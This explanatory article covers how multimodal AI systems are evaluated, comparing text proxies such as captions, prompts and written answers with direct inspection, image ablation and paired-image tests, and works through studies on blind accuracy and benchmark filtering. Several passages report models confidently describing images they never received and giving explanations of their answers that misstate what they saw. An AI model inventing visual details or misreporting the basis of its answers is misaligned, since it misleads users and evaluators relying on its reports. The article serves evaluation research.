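# Evaluating multimodal AI through text descriptions and by looking at the images

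## What does it mean to evaluate an image system through text?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text and images. People use these models to read scanned documents, answer questions about photographs and draw pictures on request. In many tests of these models, nobody looks at an image during scoring. The evaluator grades a written answer, counts words in captions or sorts the requests that users typed, and takes the result to show what the system did with the image. Text used in place of an image in this way is a text proxy. Text proxies raise a concern about construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, describes as whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

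### The systems and the tests

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can write a caption for a photograph or answer a question about it, such as how many people it shows, a task that researchers call visual question answering. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the usual design into three parts. A visual encoder cuts the picture into small patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns them into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A language model writes the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A fusion mechanism lets the language model use the picture's vectors as it writes. The model therefore picks each token from a probability distribution of the form *p*(next token | question and reply so far, picture). The picture need not affect this distribution. A language model trained on a lot of writing about streets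 can produce a fluent sentence about a street without any picture, and this causes much of the trouble with text-based tests of VLMs.

An image generator takes a written prompt, sometimes together with a picture to edit, and returns a picture. Many generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, leaving a picture that roughly fits the prompt.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 522 questions about photographs and video clips. Each question comes with the picture or clip, a reference answer written by a person, and a rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria. Most of the rubrics have a single criterion, and an answer must meet every criterion in its rubric to count as correct. A judge, which is a model that grades another model's output, applies the rubric. When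 developers use a judge's scores to train the other model, they call the judge a reward model. Simpler tests need no judge. The *AITE Overview* from NIST, the US standards agency, lists three tests from 2026 in which a model receives text and an image and responds in text, and a formula such as an average error rate produces the score.

Images in research collections usually come with text attached. A caption describes the picture in a sentence or so. Metadata is more structured: object labels, coordinates, perhaps a description of the scene. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, print both for one photograph. Its five captions describe people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park. Its metadata lists each object with a position, such as a person at [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694], four numbers that fix the edges of a rectangle as fractions of the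 picture's width and height. (People who run AI tests also use "metadata" for records of the test run itself, such as timestamps and model names.)

### Four places where text replaces the image

In an invented example, a photograph of a street corner shows a sign that reads ALDER STREET 14, with a leaf covering the next digit. The full number is 147, but nobody could tell that from the photograph. The model is asked what number the sign shows.

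A good answer gives the 14 and adds that the last digit can't be seen. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), a paper on models that invent text when they read images, applies much the same standard to each character. A model should copy the characters that are clear, include those a person could still make out through the blur, and leave a space for those nobody could read. Real benchmarks also include questions that an image can't fully answer. Guo and colleagues ask what caused a pile of debris, and the reference answer is that the picture doesn't show the cause. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the 25 models they tested, answered that it was an earthquake.

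An evaluator can replace the photograph in a test with a written description, such as "a street sign reads Alder Street 14, and a leaf hides the last digit", and then ask the question. If the model replies correctly, it shows that it understood the sentence, but the evaluator did the visual work of finding the sign, reading it and noticing the leaf. A careless description, such as "a sign for 147 Alder Street", also removes the uncertainty that made the question hard.

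Whether text can stand in for images depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), researchers rewrote 1,813 questions about images so that each named its subject, and found that all but seven could then be answered without the image. Nearly every model scored roughly 10 to 20 points higher on the text version, while the order of the models stayed broadly the same. The text version was therefore a fair substitute for ranking those models, but it greatly overestimated how well they would do with the actual pictures. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues present the same moral dilemma as a short text, as a caption that the model writes from a picture, and as the picture itself, to separate the effect of a longer, busier description from the effect of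 vision.

A judge can also receive text instead of the image. Suppose the VLM does get the photograph and answers "147". The judge gets that answer with a caption, "a green street sign beside a tree", and an object list with coordinates for the sign and the tree. Neither helps it check the last digit, so it can only assess whether the answer is plausible. Richer metadata could make things worse. If someone filled in a "sign text" field from the city's address register, it would read ALDER STREET 147, and the judge would mark an invented digit as correct. A rubric that required the answer to say that the last digit is hidden would fix this, but someone would have to look at the photograph to write it.

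*The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (2025) relied on this kind of evidence for part of its analysis. The researchers had GPT-4o, a VLM, describe each of 4,800 generated pictures in detail, then coded each term as present in or absent from the description. If a picture showed a cage but GPT-4o did not mention it, the cage would be coded as absent.

Evaluators also use text in place of the image when they judge a model's output. They take a VLM's correct answer as proof that it saw the answer in the image. If the answer key has 147, then "147" earns full marks whether the model read the digit, guessed it (a one in ten chance, even with no other clue) or knew the street from its training data. Language habits push models towards complete and tidy answers. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) raises the possibility that the knowledge of language that makes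 VLMs strong readers also leads them to silently correct faulty text when they should copy it. That work concerns altered characters in full view, so it bears only indirectly on a hidden digit, but the same tendency would apply to a misspelt sign.

Evaluators of image generators tend to treat the prompt as a record of the picture. Someone asks for "a street sign reading ALDER STREET 14 with a leaf over the last digit", and the prompt goes into the dataset. The picture might show three clear digits, or no leaf, or ALDRE STREET, and the prompt would be the same in every case. Safety work on generated images often uses prompts this way. *ImageGem* (2025), a dataset of generated pictures and users' reactions to them, includes a safety check that runs a text classifier over the prompts, and *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) sorts prompts into categories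 of harm. Both analyses describe what people asked for, which may differ from what the generators drew.

Last, an evaluator can rely on the model's own report of what it saw. Asked how it got 147, the VLM might write that the 7 is partly visible behind the leaf, even though no part of it is. The model generates its explanation token by token, just as it generates its answer, so the explanation can be wrong for the same reasons. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without attaching any. The models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, sometimes as specific as a licence plate. A reader who had only the text could not tell such a description, which the researchers call a mirage, from a description of a real photograph.

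### Why evaluators use text anyway

The obvious reasons to evaluate through text are cost and speed. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) cites the high cost of human evaluation as the reason for using model judges, which are also fast. Those judges are cheaper still when they read text. In the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, the question, rubric and reference answer for a task together average about 128 words, while a video clip can run to 500 frames. With 25 models and three attempts at each task, the video half alone requires about 17,500 gradings.

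Some judges could not read images at all. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write training conversations about photographs in 2023, their version accepted only text, so they gave it captions and box coordinates and had it write answers as if from an assistant looking at the picture. This limitation has mostly disappeared, since the leading models now accept images. Guo and colleagues grade with Claude Opus 5, which can read pictures and is one of the models they test, but they withhold the picture so that the judge does not reinterpret what people have already established it shows. Their choice is understandable, since Claude Opus 5 solved only 30.5% of the tasks itself.

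Text also leaves records that are easy to audit. An auditor can search ten thousand written answers for a phrase, or read a judge's one-line justification for each verdict, much faster than they could review ten thousand pictures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, advises outside testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge. Some images are also harmful to look at, or illegal to view or hold, so most evaluators can work only with the prompt or a label.

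These are decent reasons, but the same guide points out a risk. Evaluators who decide to automate grading drift towards whatever a machine can score easily, and a convenient proxy can replace what they set out to measure. The guide recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For images, that check helps only if the humans look at the pictures, because a person who reads only "147" beside an answer key that has 147 will agree with the machine.

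### Looking, measuring and changing

Direct inspection is any step in an evaluation where a person, a model or a measuring program examines the image itself. There are three ways to do this, and they are useful for somewhat different questions.

The simplest method is to look at the image. A person who zooms in on the street sign notices the leaf and marks "147" as unsupported. A model can also check the image. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of visual search in crowded scenes, first compares each answer with the reference by exact match, and if that fails, it passes the image, the question and both answers to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three human reviewers then audited 1,800 of the graded answers and accepted 44.06% as correct, compared with 47.28% for the automatic procedure. A gap of about three percentage points is small enough for many purposes, though it could change which of two closely matched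 models scores higher. A judge that is given the image may also fail to use it.

Measuring means running a program that extracts a specific quantity from the pixels. A text recogniser could return the characters on the sign with a confidence for each one, and a segmentation program, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, could work out how much of the last digit the leaf covers. Such programs are easy to repeat and apply the same standard to every picture. But they make mistakes, and each does only the job its developers built it for, so a program that counts digits will not detect that the sign is upside down.

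The remaining method is to change the image and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the crudest version, called image ablation, researchers run the same test with the picture removed, blanked or swapped. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and clips from their benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, which is good evidence that the questions as a whole cannot be answered from their wording. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, make finer changes. For yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture, they locate the object with a detection program, outline it with a segmentation program, and either black it out or have an image model replace it with something unrelated. After a replacement the right answer is always "no", but the six VLMs tested still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time.

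An evaluator could change the street sign photograph by removing the leaf to reveal the 7, replacing the 7 with a visible 3, or blanking the whole image. A model that answers "147" every time is not getting the last digit from the picture. A model that answers "147" when the leaf covers the digit but "143" when the 3 is visible can read the sign, but guesses when the digit is hidden. These changes distinguish the two models, whereas looking at the original photograph would show only that the last digit was unsupported in both cases. Someone still has to look or measure to establish the right answer.

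The same test works on judges of generated pictures. The evaluator keeps the prompt, swaps in a picture that clearly does not match it, and checks whether the score drops.

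## Does a correct answer show that the model used the image?

A correct answer is good evidence that a model used the image only if the model would probably have got the question wrong without it. The simplest check is image ablation, which means removing the images and testing the model again. On many popular benchmarks, this lowers accuracy much less than one would expect.

### Accuracy without images

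Asadi and colleagues, who found that models confidently describe images they never received, also measured how often models answer correctly without the images. They tested four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME ask about academic subjects and videos, while VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM ask about radiology scans, microscope images and medical cases. Each model answered every question with the images and again without them. They kept the wording the same, so the instructions still referred to "the microscopy image" when there was none. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

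The researchers call this ratio the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 47.9% of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro without images (829 questions) and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score, the first accuracy divided by the second, is 0.63.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 63% of GPT-5.1's performance owes nothing to vision, because some of those 829 answers were probably lucky. Each question has four options, so picking at random gives 25%. A model that was completely lost without images, but scored 76% with them, would still have a mirage score of 0.33. VQA-RAD is worse, since all its questions are yes/no. A model with 80% accuracy that could only toss a coin without the scan would get 0.63 there. Subtracting chance from both figures for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro gives:

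(0.479 − 0.25) ÷ (0.760 − 0.25) ≈ 0.45

So GPT-5.1 kept a little under half of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for a test of visual understanding. The counts Asadi and colleagues publish allow the same calculation for three models on three benchmarks. The last column gives accuracy after a filter called B-Clean, described below.

| Benchmark (chance level) | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance | With images, after B-Clean |
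|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 52.3% |
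| MicroVQA (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 | 23.2% |

These figures weaken one of the paper's headline claims, which is that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the extra accuracy that images added. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro that is true of the raw figures (47.9 points against 28.1) but false once 25 points go to luck. For Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM it isn't true even of the raw figures, perhaps because the counts come from a separate run. Gemini 3 Pro is also the best of the three models with images and the worst without them on every benchmark, so a stronger model does not have to lean harder on text. (It may just have declined to answer more often when it noticed that the image was missing.)

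How much the image matters depends heavily on the kind of question. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without images on questions from ten benchmarks. Images added 77 percentage points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, and 75 on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. They added only 3 points on MicroVQA and 1 on MedXpertQA-MM. A model can't work out the total on an invoice without seeing it, but a model with enough medical knowledge can often answer a medical question from a detailed case history and five options. The benchmark by Guo and colleagues is similar to DocVQA in this respect, since GPT-6 Astra failed almost completely on it without the pictures.

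### Where the blind answers come from

*DatBench* (2026) sorts questions that models can answer without the image into three types. Some ask for a fact, such as the number of stages in a mosquito's life cycle. Others ask about a feature that is nearly always the same, such as the colour of a toilet. In the rest, the wording contains everything needed to work out the answer.

Some benchmarks also have patterns of their own that general knowledge would not reveal. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, look for these patterns by splitting a benchmark's questions into five parts. They fine-tune a small text-only model on the questions and answers in four parts, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of video, this training added 17.9 points to the model's blind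 score, partly because more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On CV-Bench, it added 13.1 points, and books are the nearer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, training added nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, so its success there probably came from what it already knew.

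Chest X-rays provide the most striking example of learnable patterns. Asadi and colleagues took a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, a large radiology benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. This seriously undermines ReXVQA as a measure of the ability to read X-rays. The result is weaker evidence about the abilities of the other models and the radiologists, because the other models had not had the same training and the radiologists presumably had not studied the training questions.

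How an evaluator removes the image also affects accuracy. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 without images in two ways. In "mirage mode", they left the image out without saying so. In "guess mode", they added a sentence saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage mode in 23, higher in guess mode in 5, and equal in 2. They suggest that a model which behaves as if it has an image draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess, though they acknowledge that this mechanism is an inference. A more mundane explanation is that the extra sentence may make the model answer more cautiously. They also tested only one model. Under either explanation, evaluators who tell a model that the image is missing will probably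 underestimate how well it can score from text alone.

Some of the blind accuracy may also come from memory. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better when the prompt named the benchmark than when it didn't, and the researchers' standard prompts named it.

### Filtering out the questions that models can answer blind

If some questions don't need the image, an obvious remedy is to drop them. MMStar and MMMU-Pro, both from 2024, did this with the text-only models of the time, and GPT-5.1 can now answer nearly half of MMMU-Pro blind. Asadi and colleagues therefore propose to repeat the filtering for each new comparison. Their method, B-Clean, works as follows:

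1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and record which questions each one gets right.
2. Remove every question that at least one model got right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove whatever it can answer too.
4. Test all the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, leaving out the optional step. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark, leaving 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. Most scores fell, some steeply, and the order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

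B-Clean would remove many questions even if the models guessed at random. Three independent guessers would all get a four-option question wrong with probability (3/4)³, or 42%, so B-Clean would remove the other 58%. With five options, it would remove 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%. With the real models, it removed 75% of the four-option questions and 74% and 77% of the five-option ones. That is clearly more than chance would produce, but chance alone would account for most of each figure. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models, and it flagged 61.0% of multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 69.9% that five random guessers would flag (the models sometimes declined or returned nothing). On open-ended questions without a yes/no answer, where guessing hardly helps, the rule flagged 17.5%.

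The models' correct blind answers don't seem to be only luck. Given the three models' blind accuracies, about 85% of MMMU-Pro would have been removed if their successes were unrelated. The actual figure was 75%, so the models tended to get the same questions right, as would happen if the wording of some questions hints at the answer.

The scores after filtering are harder to interpret than they look. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% that random picking would give. It would be odd if seeing the image made a model worse than chance, and the filter offers a better explanation. B-Clean keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 answered wrongly from the text. If the image doesn't help and GPT-5.1 repeats its earlier answer, that answer is certain to be wrong. A model that ignored images completely and always gave the same answer to the same question would score exactly zero.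 So part of the fall from 61.5% to 15.4% follows from how the filter chose the questions. (Chance variation may contribute as well, since 15.4% of 240 questions is 37 correct answers, where random picking would average 48.)

The filter is also more likely to keep faulty questions, because a model that reasons correctly will be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found 695 questions across 18 benchmarks that none of 12 models answered correctly even with the image. Human checkers confirmed faults in 27.8% of them.

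The changes in ranking are weak evidence too. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning. The other two models swapped places on two of them, by about five questions out of 428 on MMMU-Pro and about ten out of 514 on MedXpertQA-MM.

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say that nobody should treat the cleaned scores as absolute measures or compare them with the scores of models that took no part in the filtering, that some compromised questions may remain, and that a high removal rate doesn't prove a benchmark is bad. B-Clean is more convincing when a model does well. Gemini 3 Pro got 72.8% of the cleaned MMMU-Pro questions right after failing all of them without the images, and it could hardly have done that without using the images.

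Two other groups have designed filters that are less sensitive to luck. Yuan and colleagues ask five models each question eight times without the image, and remove the question only if average accuracy exceeds 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions. Models that only guessed would almost never exceed these thresholds. The rule removed 40.7% of 23,250 questions. After the team also dropped questions that were too easy or faulty, 27 models ranked in almost the same order as on the full set (rank correlation 0.98, where 1 means an identical order).

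Brown and colleagues compare their filter with removing the same number of questions at random, a control that B-Clean lacks. They cut 54% of VSI-Bench using hand-written rules that target predictable answers. For a model they had fine-tuned on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without vision grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, but stayed at 12.4 when they removed questions at random. On MMMU, however, their automated filter did no better than random removal.

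### Why training allows a model to ignore images

Ahmed and colleagues give a short mathematical account of why a model trained on pairs of images and questions can learn to do without the images. A VLM is usually trained to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. For a question *Q*, an image *V* and an answer *A*, the entropy H(A|Q) measures how uncertain the answer is given only the question, and H(A|Q,V) measures how uncertain it is given the image as well. The difference between them, I(A;V|Q), is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. The researchers call this quantity text-sufficiency, which is a slightly confusing name because a low value means that the text is sufficient.

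Their Proposition 1 says that the best possible model that ignores images has an average loss exactly I(A;V|Q) higher than the best possible model overall. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that the true probabilities of the answers in some situation are *p*, and the model predicts *r*. Its average loss is

−Σ p(a) log r(a) = H(p) + KL(p‖r)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *r* is from *p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. The best prediction is therefore the true distribution, and the loss that remains is its entropy. A model that uses the image can match p(a|q,v), so its lowest average loss is H(A|Q,V). A model that ignores the image has to make the same prediction for every image that might accompany a question. The best it can do is p(a|q), with average loss H(A|Q). Subtracting one from the other gives

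H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

If a training set asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture, 90% of the answers are "yes", and the X-ray always makes the answer clear, then ignoring the X-rays loses 0.47 bits of information per question. If the answers were evenly split, it would lose 1 bit. For a clearly visible digit on a street sign, with all ten digits equally likely, ignoring the image loses 3.3 bits. If a leaf completely hides the digit, ignoring the image loses nothing, because the image doesn't help identify the digit.

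The proposition is about what the loss permits for a model flexible enough to match any distribution. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that training actually produces a model that ignores images. If the image adds any information to the text, using it still lowers the loss slightly. But the incentive is weak when the text nearly settles the answer, and a VLM usually starts from a language model that is already very good with text. Ordinary training sets also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't penalize a model for answering without an image.

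### When accuracy rises and reliance on the image falls

Developers often follow this first stage with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and earns a reward for the correct ones. This reward does not depend on how the model reached the answer. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy still rose, including on test questions, when blank or random images replaced the real ones during training.

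Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for the same effect in medicine. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model: the original, one with reinforcement learning on text-only medical questions, and one with reinforcement learning on questions with medical images. Each version answered 400 questions from four benchmarks with the right image, with a plain grey image, and with an image from a different question in the same benchmark. They used three measures:

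- The Visual Reliance Score is accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the wrong one.
- Blank Drop is accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the grey one.
- Image Sensitivity is the share of questions on which the model changes its answer when the wrong image replaces the right one, whether or not either answer is correct.

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, added a condition with no image, which is in the last row of the table.

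| | Original model | Trained on text | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual Reliance Score (points) | 12.7 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Blank Drop (points) | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Image Sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Accuracy with no image | 34.5% | 47.0% | 54.8% |

The version trained on images had the highest accuracy, and its answers depended least on which image it received. Without an image, its accuracy fell by only four points.

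The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, though. In the follow-up, the rise in accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8% was not statistically significant. The fall in Image Sensitivity is stronger evidence, at about 2.4 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. But Image Sensitivity has no clear ideal value, because a model that reads scans perfectly will give the same answer twice when asked whether the liver is normal if both scans show a normal liver. The two papers also report the same scores for the wrong-image condition but describe it differently, as an image from another question in the first paper and as the original image cut up and shuffled in the second.

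The measures can also conflict. On VQA-RAD, training on images raised the Visual Reliance Score from 0.09 to 0.17, while Image Sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%. Accuracy with no image rose sharply, yet Blank Drop barely changed. One possible reason, which neither paper tests, is that the original model declined to answer more often when it was given no image.

In the follow-up, the team also tried to fix the problem through training. They gave the model an extra reward whenever its answer changed after they swapped in a similar image with a different correct answer. Accuracy rose to 63.3%, a significant gain over the original. But when they shuffled the image, the new model kept its answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original. Zafar and colleagues call their own method an incomplete fix.

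Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily weaken a model's use of images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained one model on real images and another on the same 2,880 prompts with a grey canvas in place of every image. The second gained essentially nothing, and the first scored zero when the test images were grey. A model trained on the real images with captions from which it could read the answer earned nearly full reward in training without learning the visual skill. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, blind training had recovered much of the gain. Models learn to use images when the text doesn't give the answer away, which is roughly what Proposition 1 would lead one to expect, although the proposition covers a different kind of training.

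### What to put in place of the image

Removing the image shows whether a model needed it to answer correctly, but not whether the model used it. A model that can correctly answer "white" without seeing a photograph of a toilet, because most toilets are white, may still use the photograph when it has it. To test whether the model used the image, an evaluator has to change the image and check whether the answer changes to match.

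A blank image is the easiest replacement, but a model can learn to recognize one without interpreting what any image shows. Ahmed and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with blank images, wrong images from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and wrong images from another field. It answered as if the image supported the question for 74% of the blanks, 38% of the same-field images and 24% of the other-field images. After they trained it to refuse in all three cases, the rates fell to 0.4%, 24% and 3.5%, so a test that used only blanks would have missed most of the remaining problem. The training also raised the share of questions with valid images that the model failed to answer from 3% to 15%.

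A wrong image is a stricter test if it resembles the original but gives the question a different correct answer. Zafar and colleagues searched for the most similar such image for each question. The swap lowered their models' scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. So models of the same family can depend heavily on the image in one subject and hardly at all in another, and a good result on everyday photographs is weak evidence that a model uses the image in radiology.

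Paired-image tests check whether a model uses the image by asking each question about two similar images that have different correct answers. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer never gets credit, and one that picks at random between the two correct answers gets credit at most a quarter of the time. The idea dates from the second version of the VQA dataset in 2017, and NaturalBench used it again in 2024.

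A current example is VS-Bench, from *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), which has 800 pairs of charts, geometry diagrams and other technical images. As *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) explains, the two images in a pair share a layout and style but differ in one detail that decides the answer. They also have the same resolution, so the amount of image data doesn't reveal the swap. The model reasons about the first image, then the evaluator replaces it with the second and asks the model to check its work. A model that uses the second image for this check should change its answer.

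Other recent benchmarks still rely on removing the images, which works well when the questions are good. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), accuracy collapsed when the researchers withheld the images. Reinforcement learning on those questions improved a small model's accuracy, including on question sets it had not trained on.

All of these tests describe a model's behaviour over many questions. It is harder to tell whether a particular correct answer came from the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the model's responses with and without the image, and treats a close match as a sign that the model did not use the image. The researchers call this label a proxy, and it can mislead. If a model answers "147" both with and without the photograph of the street sign, it may have only remembered the address, or it may have also read the number when the photograph was present.

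## Can a description replace the picture in a test?

An evaluator can replace an image with a written description instead of just removing it. This can go wrong if the description leaves out or misstates something the question depends on. Even if it doesn't, a model may respond differently to facts given in words than to the same facts shown in an image.

### How much a caption keeps

If a captioner writes a caption *C* from the image alone, the text-sufficiency I(A;V|Q), or what the image adds to the question, splits into two parts:

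I(A;V|Q) = I(A;C|Q) + I(A;V|Q,C)

The first part is what the caption keeps. The second is what the image could still add for someone who has read the caption.

The formula comes from the chain rule for mutual information, which lets us count the information from two sources in either order. If we count the caption first, the caption and image together supply I(A;C|Q) + I(A;V|Q,C). If we count the image first, they supply I(A;V|Q) + I(A;C|Q,V). That last term is zero because a caption written from the image adds nothing about the answer once we have the image. Setting the two totals equal gives the formula. Mutual information is never negative, so the caption can't carry more information about the answer than the image does.

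This still holds if the captioner also sees the question, but not if the captioner has other facts about the answer. In the street sign example, someone fills in the hidden digit from the city's address register.

Suppose a photograph shows a cup and a plate. The cup is red or blue, and it stands to the left or right of the plate, with all four combinations equally likely. The caption, "a red cup and a plate", gives only the colour. The picture supplies one bit of information about colour and one about position, but the caption keeps only the bit about colour. Someone working from the caption would score 100% on questions about colour and, by guessing, 50% on average on questions about position. An evaluator who asked only about colour would conclude that captions replace pictures perfectly.

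The formula measures the information available in principle, which may differ from what a model can use. If the captioner always swapped the two colours, the caption would still contain the full bit, because a reader who knew about the swap could undo it. A reader who didn't know would get every colour question wrong. Although a caption never holds more information than its picture, a model that reads text well but interprets images poorly may still score higher with the caption.

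### What captions lose

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures what is lost when a description replaces the image, using 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image. The images include everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages, and first-person or robot footage. A vision-language model describes each image without seeing the questions, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answers them from the description alone. The team removed beforehand the questions that Qwen2.5-72B could answer without any description.

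GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly from the images. Accuracy was about 9 points lower when Qwen answered from GPT-5's captions instead. The loss was 9 to 16 points for the strong proprietary models and 11 to 32 for the open ones. It also varied by subject, and with GPT-5's captions it was 5 points on shopping pages and 14 on the robot and first-person scenes. With captions from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, the losses on those subjects were 25 and 42 points.

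Lengthening captions from about 21 words to about 317 raised scores by 34 points on average, but lengthening them further to 471 words added less than half a point. Giving the captioner a list of aspects to cover, such as colour and object presence, made the captions less useful because models tended to fill in the list like a form.

A model's accuracy with images is a poor guide to the quality of its captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when Qwen answered from their captions. (The paper's introduction suggests a difference of up to 32 points for this pair, but that figure belongs to GPT-5 and LLaVA.)

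These losses are probably a little too high. The VLM answers the questions when it has the image, but Qwen answers them when there is only a caption, so some of the errors may be Qwen's. GPT-5 also helped write the questions, and a question could skip human review only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the reference answer. That raises the image scores of those two models. Neither problem explains why LLaVA's captions lost more than three times as much as GPT-5's when Qwen answered from both.

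*CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) scores the facts a caption omits separately from the facts it gets wrong. People wrote long descriptions of 300 images, and the team broke each description into a checklist of single facts. A text-only judge then decides whether a model's caption gets each fact right, gets it wrong or doesn't mention it.

coverage = (right + wrong) ÷ all facts on the list

precision = right ÷ (right + wrong)

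Suppose the list for the cup photograph has four facts: the cup is red, it is left of the plate, the plate is white and the table is wooden. The caption "a blue cup on a wooden table" addresses two of them, the cup's color and the table's material, but gets only the material right, so coverage and precision are both 50%. Their product, 25%, is the share of the listed facts that the caption conveys correctly. Coverage alone can overstate a caption's accuracy, because false statements about listed facts also raise it.

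Among the open models, coverage ranged from 41.2% to 68.5% and precision from 45.1% to 86.1%, and models that scored high on one did not always score high on the other. Low coverage makes some test questions unanswerable. Low precision is worse in one respect, because a model that reasons correctly from a false caption gets a wrong answer, and the evaluator may blame its reasoning. CAPEval's precision score covers only the facts on its list, so a caption that adds a dog to the cup photograph keeps its score unless an item on the list contradicts it.

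### Where captions seem to do as well

Other results are much more favorable to captions. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) uses 1,422 questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities, 610 of them with images. GPT-4o wrote a caption for every image. On the questions with images, the text-only model DeepSeek-V3 scored 66.8% without captions and 74.1% with them. GPT-4o's score rose from 68.3% to 72.9%.

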